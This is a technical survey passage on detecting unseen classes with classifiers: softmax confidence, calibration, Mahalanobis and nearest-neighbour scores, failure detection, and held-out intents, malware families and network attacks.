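Suppose a classifier distinguishes horses from donkeys by their ears, size and tail. Each horse-like feature adds 2 to the logit for "horse", and each donkey-like feature adds 2 to the logit for "donkey". A typical horse gets logits of 6 and 0, which give a top probability of 99.8%. A mule has a donkey's long ears but a horse's size and tail, so its logits are 4 and 2 and its top probability is 88%. A detector that rejects inputs with a top probability below 95% would accept the horse and reject the mule.

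Even the mule is detectable only if the network has learned several features. Ears alone are enough to tell horses from donkeys, so the network may not learn to use anything else. If the ears add 6 to the donkey logit and the other features add nothing, the mule gets logits of 0 and 6 and is classified as a donkey with 99.8% probability. The classifier can also be uncertain about known animals. In the original classifier, a photograph that shows only a horse's ears gets logits of 2 and 0, which give the same top probability as the mule.

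Now suppose the known classes are dogs, cars, ships and aeroplanes, and the new animal is a wolf. Its muzzle, fur and legs are evidence for "dog", and nothing about it suggests the other classes. With logits of 6, 0, 0 and 0, its top probability is 99.3%, the same as a typical dog's. If the researcher had divided the dogs into breeds, the classifier might have split the wolf's probability between huskies and German shepherds. But it might also split a husky's probability this way, so the breed labels would help only if wolves looked more ambiguous than the known breeds.

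The held-out automobiles that Ahmed and Courville found hard to detect fit this account, since they closely resemble only trucks. Deer fit it less well, because their closest relative among the known classes is presumably the horse, yet they were the easiest class to detect. The number of similar known classes is therefore a poor predictor of detection difficulty on its own.

A classifier can confidently give a new class a known label even when the two classes are unrelated in meaning. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier of cats and dogs that confidently labels an aeroplane as one of the two because the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

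Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, tried to correct the overconfidence by adding random noise to a trained network's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. They expected these changes to differ between known and unseen examples. This worked when the classes were well separated, but the two groups overlapped when unseen examples closely resembled known ones, so they had to add two more classifiers. The wolf presents the same problem, although their data were not images.

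### More accurate classifiers

In 2021, Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher closed-set accuracy tend to detect unseen classes better. They tested the top softmax probability and two versions of reciprocal point learning on the usual small benchmarks, from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC for detecting unseen classes was 0.95.

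Some of this correlation comes from differences between the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and new digits are easy to detect, while TinyImageNet is hard for both tasks. Mixing such datasets would produce a high correlation even if a better classifier did not improve detection on any one of them.

Their ImageNet experiments avoid this problem because all the networks have the same known classes. Across different types of network, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard unseen classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was 0.99 and 1.00 respectively, though this comparison includes only a few networks.

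Improving one classifier step by step gives more direct evidence. With 30 passes through the training images, the number Neal and colleagues used, the top softmax probability had an AUROC of 57.7% on TinyImageNet. With 100 passes, the AUROC rose to 68.9%. The table shows how further changes affected the same type of network, using the maximum logit as the score instead of the top softmax probability.

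| Training, with each change added to the previous ones | Closed-set accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes, random cropping | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger image distortions | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Gradual start to the learning rate, label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

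With the improved training and only one network, the top softmax probability reached 82.7%, 25 points above the old baseline, without a new detector.

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because similar gains in AUROC came with very different gains in accuracy. The changes in the second row add 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC, while those in the fifth add only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.8 points of AUROC. One of the changes in the fifth row, label smoothing, directly affects the network's confidence by moving part of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

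Vaze and colleagues also applied the improved training to competing methods. On held-out CIFAR-10 classes, Neal and colleagues' detector lost its small lead over the top softmax probability and fell 2.9 points behind. The improved version of reciprocal points, the strongest competitor they retrained, scored about the same on average as the maximum logit. Many earlier gains over the baseline may therefore have come from comparing a well-trained network with a poorly trained one.

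### Why calibration is not enough

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation by calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its top probability always equals its chance of being right:

P(predicted class = true class | top probability = p) = p, for every p

Among pictures with a top probability of 70%, for example, it would label 70% correctly.

Their argument begins with the training loss, cross-entropy. It is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A network that minimised it on unlimited data would therefore be perfectly calibrated. They assume that networks with fewer test errors come closer to this ideal. If low confidence is a more reliable sign of error in such networks, it should also be a more reliable sign of a new class.

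The last step does not follow, because the definition covers only known classes. Suppose two classifiers of the six CIFAR-10 animals are perfectly calibrated and make identical predictions for every animal picture. One gives every truck a top probability of 20%, and the other gives every truck 100%. The first would detect trucks very well and the second would not detect them at all, but they would get the same result on any calibration test on animals.

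Applying the definition to trucks as well does not help. Every animal label is wrong for a truck, so a calibrated top probability would have to be 0, but with six known classes the largest probability is never below one sixth.

Calibration is also a poor guide to whether a score ranks pictures well. A classifier that gives each of the six animals a probability of one sixth for every picture is perfectly calibrated if the animals are equally common, but it cannot detect a new class because every picture gets the same score.

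Vaze and colleagues offer a second explanation that does include measurements on unseen classes. At the start of training on six CIFAR-10 classes, images from known and unseen classes had features of similar overall size. During training, the features of images from known classes grew much more. Large features reduce the loss when the network labels an image correctly but increase it when the network is wrong, so training tends to keep the features of difficult images small. They suggest that a better network treats images from new classes like difficult images.

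Using feature size alone as the score detected the held-out classes very well, which supports this explanation. But this score also assumes that images from a new class are hard for the network to classify. A picture of a wolf that resembles an easy picture of a dog can still have large features.

### Fifty-six versions of the same network

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the link to accuracy across a much wider range of training methods. They applied 21 detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The eight OOD test sets ranged from the hard classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark to handwritten digits and artificial images.

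Detection improved with accuracy only up to a point. Among networks less accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%), the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Among the rest, it was −0.08. The less accurate networks were mostly trained on images altered to cause errors, and this training reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

With a correlation of −0.08, accuracy is almost useless for choosing among the better-trained networks in this collection, but the correlation is too weak to show that more accurate networks are generally worse at detection. Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall in each group of test sets, including the near-OOD group. But only one of the eight test sets takes new classes from the same collection as the training images, so the study is less direct evidence about held-out classes than Vaze and colleagues' experiments.

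The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Vaze and colleagues began with a badly undertrained network, where almost any improvement could help, and they also noticed that the trend was less clear at very high accuracy. Their near-perfect correlation among ResNets came from comparing networks of different sizes, whereas Krumpl and colleagues kept the size fixed and changed only the training. A larger network may learn more features that help with both classification and detection, while some training methods improve accuracy in ways that interfere with detection.

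Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, making known and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart. The decline in detection at high accuracy was large for ReAct and SCALE but negligible for GEN, which uses a generalised form of entropy. ReAct and SCALE depend on unusually strong responses inside the network, which these training methods change.

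The detector and the training method therefore have to be chosen together. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the combination of network and detector explained 21%, more than either the network or the detector alone. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, well ahead of the top softmax probability, but its performance varied widely between them. These ranks also include results on digits and artificial images, so they don't show that SCALE would be a good choice for new classes from ImageNet.

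### Uncertain labels on known images

Li and colleagues object that these scores measure only label uncertainty, and their objection still applies with better training. They tested this with ImageNet photographs that fit several known classes, such as a picture of a desk with a keyboard and a monitor, each of which has its own ImageNet class. They identified these photographs from existing human annotations and compared them with the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. For five networks, including a very large one with broad pre-training, uncertainty measures and logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%.

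This result applies only to the ambiguous known photographs. The same kind of score reaches roughly 80% when separating ImageNet-OOD from all ordinary ImageNet photographs. The comparison with the ambiguous photographs is still fair because annotators chose them by their content, not by their scores. A user whose photographs often contain several objects should therefore expect many false alarms.

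New classes can also produce very little uncertainty. Li and colleagues gave the networks pictures of striped textures, which were not a known class, and every score they tried did about as well as guessing. They then tested 14 networks on several OOD datasets with the top softmax probability, entropy, the maximum logit and energy. On average, thresholds that accepted 95% of the images from known classes also accepted over 60% of the unfamiliar images (FPR@95).

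An FPR@95 above 60% is a good reason not to rely on a score to catch most new classes, but the score can still contain useful, if limited, information. For example, if the scores of known and unseen images follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 80% corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 68%.

#### Epistemic uncertainty and more training data

One response to Li and colleagues' criticism is to measure only epistemic uncertainty, which should stay low for a photograph with several valid labels. They argue, however, that epistemic uncertainty disappears as the amount of known data grows. With unlimited data, the model is certain of its weights even though new classes still exist.

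To demonstrate this, they trained a final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks from the features of an existing ResNet-18. To model epistemic uncertainty, they estimated a distribution over the layer's weights instead of a single set. As they added training images of the known classes, this distribution narrowed and detection of unseen classes got worse, until it was almost the same as with a single set of weights.

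The argument assumes that the known data determine all the weights, which is easier to achieve for one layer on fixed features than for a whole network. Suppose every cat in the training set has fur and whiskers, and every truck has neither. One network could recognise cats by fur and another by whiskers, and they would agree on every training picture, however many there were. But only the first would classify a fur coat as a cat. Unlimited data from known classes therefore does not necessarily remove all epistemic uncertainty about a new class, but the remaining uncertainty may not be high for the classes a user wants to detect.

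### Errors and new classes are different targets

Using label uncertainty is much easier to defend if the aim is to avoid errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most work on OOD detection has this stated aim, but its tests measure something else. Like Kim and colleagues, they count every wrong label as a failure.

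They illustrate this with a classifier of apes and bears. The classifier fails on an ape of an unfamiliar species only if it calls the ape a bear, and the same is true of an ape of a familiar species. If the classifier mistakes a familiar ape for a bear and the system rejects it, the rejection prevents an error, but it is a false alarm for someone looking for new kinds of animal.

The two aims can rank the same two scores in opposite orders. Suppose a test has 100 images. The classifier labels 70 known images correctly and 10 incorrectly, and the other 20 belong to unseen classes. Two scores, A and B, flag the following numbers:

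| | Correctly labelled known images (70) | Mislabelled known images (10) | Unseen images (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by A | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| Flagged by B | 6 | 2 | 14 |

If the aim is to find new classes, A makes 19 mistakes (13 false alarms and 6 missed unseen images) and B makes 14 (8 false alarms and 6 missed unseen images). If the aim is to avoid errors, only the 6 correctly labelled images that each of them flags count as false alarms. A also misses 3 mislabelled and 6 unseen images, for a total of 15 mistakes, while B misses 8 mislabelled and 6 unseen images, for a total of 20.

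A and B both flag 14 images of unseen species, so B is no better at recognising that a species is new. B is better for finding new classes only because it accepts more images that the classifier got wrong, which also makes A better for avoiding errors. A biologist who checks every flagged image for new species would still benefit from using B, because 14 of its 22 flagged images are worth checking, compared with 14 of A's 27.

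### How mislabelled images change the AUROC

The same effect appears in AUROC, which combines separate comparisons. Let C be the AUROC between correctly labelled known images and unseen images, M the AUROC between mislabelled known images and unseen images, and D the AUROC between correctly labelled and mislabelled known images. If a is the closed-set accuracy and u is the share of all failures that come from unseen classes, then

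AUROC for new classes = a × C + (1 − a) × M

AUROC for failures = u × C + (1 − u) × D

A score that ranks mislabelled images as more familiar raises M and lowers D, so it is better at detecting new classes and worse at detecting failures, even if C stays the same.

Krumpl and colleagues measured all three comparisons. The table gives their averages for the top softmax probability, the nearest-neighbour distance and GRAM, which compares an image's feature statistics at several layers with those of the training images. The last two columns apply the formulas with an accuracy of 76.2% and equal numbers of unseen and mislabelled images.

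| Score | C | M | D | New classes (calculated) | Failures (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% | 87.9% | 76.1% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% | 89.7% | 69.9% |

The three scores rank in opposite orders on the two aims. The top softmax probability is slightly better than the others at separating correctly labelled images from OOD images, but it often fails to separate mislabelled images from OOD ones. GRAM is unaffected by whether the label is right. These averages include OOD images from very different sources, so GRAM's lead may not hold for held-out classes.

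The first formula also explains part of the link between accuracy and detection. If C and M stay fixed while accuracy rises from 76% to 86%, the top softmax probability gains 2.3 points of AUROC because fewer known images are mislabelled, while GRAM gains nothing. However, Krumpl and colleagues found that C and M each rose and then fell as accuracy increased.

### What the maximum logit improves

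In 2023, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found the same reversal for new classes from the ImageNet collection. They used ImageNet-OOD to score their comparison for both aims.

| Score | AUROC for new classes | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 80.7% | 84.8% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 82.5% |
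| ASH | 79.5% | 81.0% |

Despite the near tie on new classes, the top softmax probability is 2 to 6 points ahead on failures.

To explain the difference, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared how the top softmax probability and the maximum logit rank each kind of image. The two scores ranked the unseen images almost identically. The top softmax probability ranked correctly labelled images slightly higher, while the maximum logit ranked more of the mislabelled images higher. The maximum logit's lead of 0.7 points therefore comes from accepting images the classifier mislabelled, as with score B, and not from detecting new objects any better.

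They conclude that modern detectors improve on earlier benchmarks only by ignoring misclassified known images. Their detailed comparison supports this for the maximum logit, but they do not show the same breakdown for the other detectors. The results on OpenImage-O are at least consistent with this conclusion. On that dataset, ASH clearly beat the top softmax probability at detecting new classes but trailed it by 1.7 points at detecting failures. Better separation of correctly classified images from unseen ones would have helped with both tasks, so at least part of ASH's lead must come from how it treats misclassified images.

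### Failure detection on held-out classes

Jaeger and colleagues compared scores on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, and new classes. They used Kim and colleagues' measure, the average error rate among accepted images, where lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it also improves when a method makes the classifier more accurate.

One comparison on CIFAR-100 tested ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate whether a label is right, against the top softmax probability averaged over 50 runs with dropout. ConfidNet was better at separating correct from incorrect labels, but dropout improved the classifier itself, and the average error among accepted images was lower with dropout (6.7%) than with ConfidNet (7.3%).

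No method beat the top softmax probability, with or without dropout, across all the realistic sources of failure. For vision transformers on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the average error was 6.9% with the top softmax probability and 8.3% with Mahalanobis distance. Other methods did better mainly on new classes, especially those from very different datasets. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still describes OOD methods as generally weaker at failure detection, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) assesses OOD detection and failure detection jointly.

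In two of their experiments, Jaeger and colleagues ran proper held-out-class tests, removing a random 40% of the classes from SVHN's street numbers and from iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. They excluded misclassified known images from the scoring so that the results would reflect only the new classes. Every remaining error is therefore an image from a removed class that the system accepted. The table gives the average error for a convolutional network and for a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet.

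| Score | Wildlife, convolutional | Street numbers, convolutional | Wildlife, transformer | Street numbers, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 21.7% | 13.2% | 26.7% | 14.7% |
| Entropy | 21.5% | 13.2% | 26.6% | 14.7% |
| Maximum logit | 24.0% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 14.6% |
| Expected entropy with dropout | 17.5% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| Mutual information with dropout | 21.8% | 16.5% | 16.1% | 13.6% |
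| Mahalanobis distance | | | 36.0% | 12.4% |

Mahalanobis distance was the best score for street numbers and by far the worst for wildlife. Dropout helped in three of the four columns when combined with expected entropy, but it changes the classifier's predictions, so some of the difference may come from a change in accuracy.

The two dropout rows directly test whether epistemic uncertainty helps detect new classes. Mutual information, which estimates that uncertainty, should do better than expected entropy, but it did worse on the wildlife photographs with the convolutional network and practically tied elsewhere. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they could not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in practice. An ensemble of separately trained networks might produce more informative disagreement than dropout does.

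Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the top softmax probability look worse than it is. With two classes, logits of 20 and 0 and logits of 25 and 0 both give probabilities extremely close to 1. The usual 32-bit numbers store both as exactly 1, so the images tie even though their original probabilities differ. For vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect labels was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit ones. The problem was much smaller for convolutional networks, which were less confident. When a detector beats the top softmax probability on a vision transformer, rounding may therefore explain part of the difference.

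Vision-language models also tend to be more uncertain about their mistakes on known classes than about new classes. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested six classifiers on ImageNet and seven object detectors, and found that uncertainty generally identified errors on unseen classes less well than errors on known ones. The object detectors also misclassified between 1.8 and 11.7 times as many unseen objects as known ones. One exception was SigLIP, which can score each class separately with a sigmoid function, so the scores need not add up to 100%. Its sigmoid scores identified errors on unseen classes better than errors on known ones, possibly because they identified errors on known classes poorly.

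## Unseen classes in text, malware and network traffic

The comparisons so far used images, and most dedicated detectors did no better than the top softmax probability at detecting new classes. Results on text and security data can show whether this is true only of images.

A request classifier in a dialogue system sorts each message by intent, the action that the user wants. An airline's assistant might be trained on the intents "book a flight", "change a seat" and "cancel a booking". A request for a meal voucher would then belong to an unseen class. A cancellation request written in heavy slang would have a known intent but an unfamiliar style, which is a covariate shift. A held-out-class test on such data excludes every request with certain intents from training.

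### New topics and new writing styles

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared the top softmax probability with perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the three words of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the perplexity is

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1)^(−1/3) ≈ 4.6

High perplexity suggests unfamiliar text. The softmax probabilities came from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model fine-tuned to classify the known texts. The perplexity came from GPT-2, a text generator of similar size, fine-tuned on the same texts.

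They expected the two scores to respond to different changes. Suppose a text has semantic features s, which depend on its class y, and background features b, such as style, which do not. The probability of a class is then

P(y | s, b) = P(b) P(s | y) P(y) ÷ Σ P(b) P(s | k) P(k)

where the sum runs over all known classes k. P(b) appears above and below the division sign and cancels, so an ideal classifier's probabilities ignore style. Perplexity depends on both kinds of feature.

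The table shows the AUROC for both tests with new topics and three of the twelve tests in which the source changed.

| Known texts | Unfamiliar texts | Top softmax probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 categories | News, the other 36 categories | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| Wikipedia, 4 classes | Wikipedia, the other 10 classes | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Film reviews of a different length (IMDB) | 66.2% | 97.9% |
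| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 57.5% | 98.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | 67.1% | 77.9% |

The top softmax probability beat perplexity by 13 to 19 points on new topics. Perplexity did better in eleven of the twelve tests on text from a new source, where the task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, or to decide whether one sentence follows from another. This matches the image results, in which some detectors responded more strongly to a new style than to a new object. Whether that response is useful depends on the application. The SST-2 classifier labelled 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93.8% of its own test set, so rejecting the Yelp reviews would have discarded mostly correct labels.

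This comparison is harder to interpret than one between scores from the same network, because RoBERTa and GPT-2 differ in design and training, which may explain some of the gap. The classifier was also more sensitive to style than the formula implies, since detection using its top probability reached 85.9% when it was trained on Yelp and tested on SST-2 as the unseen data. The known news categories were the five most frequent ones, not a random selection.

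As Arora and colleagues moved more news categories from the known to the unseen group, detection by the top softmax probability improved, although the classifier also had fewer classes to tell apart. Replacing RoBERTa with a version about three times as large hardly changed the result on new topics, but it made the top softmax probability much better for detecting a change from film to business reviews. The researchers suggest that the larger network had learned some of the background features.

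Repetition also lowers perplexity, whatever the topic, because language models predict repeated text easily. Unfamiliar text can therefore look familiar if it is repetitive. When the phrase "and true is true" was appended five times to the unfamiliar examples, perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, far below chance.

### Held-out intents and Mahalanobis distance

Perplexity ignores the classifier, so its poor results do not show how well detectors that use the classifier's features would work. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested Mahalanobis distance on requests to dialogue systems. They ran a proper held-out-class test on one dataset, SNIPS, by randomly dividing its seven intents into known and unseen, with the known intents covering about three quarters of the data.

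The other two datasets contain separately written requests that match no known intent. In CLINC150, these requests ask for actions that the system does not support. In ROSTD, they are mostly subjective, vague or very emotional, so they also differ from the known requests in style. The table gives the AUROC for features from RoBERTa and from a convolutional network (CNN), an older design. Podolskiy and colleagues trained the CNN on top of ready-made word vectors.

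| Network and score | SNIPS, held-out intents | CLINC150 | ROSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, top softmax probability | 93.7% | 94.1% | 95.2% |
| CNN, Mahalanobis distance | 87.1% | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| RoBERTa, top softmax probability | 95.3% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis distance | 97.6% | 98.4% | 99.8% |

With the CNN, the results resemble those for images. Mahalanobis distance gained 2.9 points on the emotional requests but lost 6.6 on held-out intents. With RoBERTa, it did better on all three datasets, with a 2.3-point lead on held-out intents. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known requests, it also accepted fewer requests with held-out intents, 11.2% against 18.2%.

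The held-out result is the least certain of the three. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was 1.9 points for Mahalanobis distance and 2.8 for the top softmax probability, about as large as the gap between them. With only seven intents, the result also depends heavily on which ones are randomly held out. Podolskiy and colleagues found detection much harder when searching for film screenings was a known intent and searching for creative works was held out. For the CNN, the standard deviation for Mahalanobis distance was 9.4 points, so its deficit is uncertain too.

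The reversal still cannot come from the data or the test design, because only the network changed. They looked for the cause in the geometry of the features. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, the average features of different intents point in nearly perpendicular directions, and known requests lie close to these averages. On CLINC150, the known requests therefore vary mainly along about 150 of the network's feature directions, one for each intent, and hardly at all along the rest. The unfamiliar requests stood out in those remaining directions, and Mahalanobis distance gives deviations there the most weight. Neither the CNN nor RoBERTa without fine-tuning showed this separation.

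The extra directions helped to detect unfamiliar requests here, whereas in Li and colleagues' image experiments they mostly made new classes harder to detect. This analysis used CLINC150's separately written requests, so the result may not hold for held-out intents. Pre-training could be part of the explanation. RoBERTa was pre-trained on a large and varied body of text, and it did better than BERT, a similar network with less pre-training data. That text probably included many sentences about the held-out intents, though without labels.

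Later work finds some benefit from Mahalanobis distance for text but does not show that it is clearly the best method. *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024), a literature review, concludes that it keeps some advantage on networks like RoBERTa but has no absolute lead. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) reports gains from it when the known texts have no class labels, so there is no classifier to provide a top softmax probability for comparison.

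These experiments used networks with at most a few hundred million parameters. Today's large language models are far bigger, and their training text probably includes requests for almost any intent a researcher might hold out. If so, a held-out intent would not be new to the model, just as trucks are not new to CLIP.

### Held-out malware families

In security, the held-out class may be a malware family, a type of network attack or a website. A malware family is a group of related malicious programs, and the classifier has to detect programs that belong to none of the known families. Karunanayake and colleagues give website fingerprinting as an example of open-set recognition. The classifier identifies the site someone is visiting from traffic patterns, and it should label sites outside its list as "unknown".

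Drichel, von Brandt and Meyer (2022), in *Detecting Unknown DGAs without Context Information*, ran an unusually thorough test of this. Some malware contains a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which produces long lists of web addresses. The malware tries them one by one until it finds one the attacker has registered. Security teams want to know which DGA family generated an address, and whether that family is previously unknown.

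The study used 94 malware families, left each one out in turn and repeated this on five divisions of the data. A network classified each address as harmless or as the work of a known family, and a detector could change that result to "new family". The study used only detectors that need no examples of new families for tuning, which excluded the original versions of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector. ODIN's change to the input was also impossible because the network takes an address as a string of characters, and a character can't be changed by a small amount.

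In the table, precision is the share of "new family" answers that were right, and recall is the share of addresses from the left-out family that got this answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Drichel and colleagues calculated each figure per family and then averaged, so the F1 column is not exactly the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1, left-out family | F1, known classes |
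|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 42.6% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 80.1% |
| Local outlier factor | 16.5% | 36.0% | 20.2% | 78.9% |
| Top softmax probability, strict | 27.5% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 79.4% |
| Top softmax probability, lenient | 6.4% | 43.2% | 10.6% | 77.9% |
| Distance from family averages | 12.9% | 16.6% | 12.9% | 77.2% |

The strict version labels an address as a new family only if the probability is below the lowest value among correctly classified training addresses of the predicted family. The lenient version uses the fifth percentile of those values. Local outlier factor, a dedicated detector, checks whether an address's features are more isolated than those of its neighbours. It had a higher F1 than the top softmax probability, but its score comes from the best-performing network layer. Distance from the family averages did about as well as the strict version.

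The best method checked the network's answers against regular expressions, which describe the form a text may take. The family "fobber", for example, produces addresses of 10 to 17 letters followed by ".com" or ".net", so the network must be wrong if it answers "fobber" for an address that contains a digit. The method relies on knowing such rules, and photographs of dogs follow none, so its success is little evidence about detectors in general.

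All the scores are poor compared with the image results, partly because of the test design. At most 2,000 of roughly 113,500 test addresses came from the left-out family, so even a low false-alarm rate sharply lowers precision, though AUROC does not depend on the proportion of left-out addresses. With 93 known families, the left-out family also often closely resembles one of them. The network mistook over 90% of the addresses from "emotet" for those of "ramnit", which can produce every address of the same form. In one pair of families, 79% of the addresses from the first also came from the second, and no detector that reads only the address can tell which family produced them.

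*MDENet* (2023) reports a softmax baseline for malware programs that correctly classified 76.5% of samples from known families but had a detection accuracy of only 63.0%. *CNS-Net* (2023), which uses a similar test, calculates detection accuracy from the share of known samples accepted and the share of unknown samples rejected. If the baseline's figure is the plain average of these two shares, guessing would give 50%.

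### Held-out network attacks

Corsini and Yang (2023), in *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?*, trained a classifier on harmless traffic and three types of attack, then tested it on eight other attack types from the same dataset. Each input summarized one connection with 20 features, such as its duration and number of packets. They repeated this with three choices of known attacks. The table shows the share of unseen attack traffic that each score flagged (100% minus FPR@95) when it accepted about 95% of known traffic.

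| Score | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 33.9% | 65.1% | 61.3% |
| Variation under dropout | 48.1% | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 83.9% | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| ODIN | 20.6% | 51.4% | 58.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.7% | 32.3% | 33.4% |

ODIN and Mahalanobis distance did worse than the top softmax probability each time, even though Corsini and Yang had tuned both on other attacks. They suspect that ODIN's small, uniform change suits pixels better than traffic features, which have no fixed range. Nearest-neighbour distance had the highest average because of its results in the first choice, where two attack types made up over two thirds of the unseen traffic. One was a botnet, and nearest-neighbour distance flagged 97% of its traffic while the top softmax probability flagged none. In the second choice, nearest-neighbour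 distance flagged only 20% of one flooding attack, while the top softmax probability flagged 76%.

How well Mahalanobis distance worked again depended on the features. Corsini and Yang also trained the network with an extra loss that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre. The share that Mahalanobis distance flagged rose to 48.5%, 65.1% and 45.2%, and for the second choice of attacks it matched the top softmax probability. But their network reduced every connection to two features so that they could plot them. Two features leave little room for a new attack to look different from the known ones, and the scores might rank differently in a network with more features.

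Security results can therefore contradict the pattern found for images, but they are too few and too inconsistent to establish a different one. The best detector varied by attack, and someone choosing a detector in advance would not know which attack to expect. Corsini and Yang combined twelve detectors by flagging any connection that at least one of them rejected. This caught 93% to 99% of the unseen attacks, including some from a second dataset, but raised false alarms on harmless traffic from 5% to as much as 36%.

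### What a missed family costs

A missed attack may let an intruder in, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Suppose one connection in a thousand belongs to a new attack, and a detector flags 60% of these connections and 5% of the rest. It raises about 83 false alarms for each attack connection it catches. If each connection counts separately, the detector is worth using only if a miss does more than about 83 times as much harm as a false alarm.

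An attack usually produces many connections, and malware with a DGA tries many addresses, so an analyst can discover a new family without catching every example. For this reason, Drichel and colleagues argue that even an F1 of 19% is useful, particularly for someone who can see which computer sent the requests.

How serious a miss is also depends on which wrong label the classifier assigns. In the DGA test, the network mostly assigned missed addresses to another malicious family. The security team would still know that something was wrong, but it might apply the remedy for the wrong malware and take longer to discover the new family. A miss is more serious when the classifier labels an attack harmless, but Corsini and Yang count both kinds of miss alike.

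Analysts must label flagged samples before these can improve the classifier, so methods also need to be compared by how much of the analysts' time they take. He, Lei and colleagues (2024) built *DREAM*, a system that lets analysts correct both the family name it gives a program and its description of the program's behaviour. They report that analysts could examine over 80% fewer samples and still bring the updated classifier to 90% accuracy.

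### New families also arrive later

A held-out family in these tests may not be newer than the families used for training. Drichel and colleagues took all their malicious addresses from one archive and divided them at random, so the network could train on families that appeared after the one it was supposed to discover. All the data come from the same collection, as in a held-out-class test on images, but in practice a detector can train only on families that have already appeared. *Quantifiable Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier research in which mixing dates this way inflated the test results of malware classifiers.

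Newer samples can include changed versions of known families as well as new families. Work by He and colleagues distinguishes the two, giving the example of attackers disguising an old program. In one experiment, they tested detectors on Android apps from 2016 to 2020. The top softmax probability had an average AUROC of 64.7%, about the same as three dedicated detectors, which ranged from 64.5% to 66.7%. The detectors had to flag any app that the classifier got wrong, so the experiment measures failure detection and does not show how the scores rank on new families. The detector CADE, which measures distances from class averages, fell from 72.1% in 2016 to 48.7% in 2020.

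Detectors may be unable to tell new attacks from known ones when the traffic comes from a different network. Corsini and Yang also tested their classifier on traffic recorded on another network a year earlier. Their detectors flagged over 70% of the harmless traffic, as well as attack types that the classifier had trained on. The high detection rates on that dataset are therefore poor evidence that the detectors recognise new attacks.

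Researchers could separate the two changes by training only on samples from before a family first appeared, then comparing that family with samples of known families from the same later months and network. A detector that reacts only to the date would then score about 50%.
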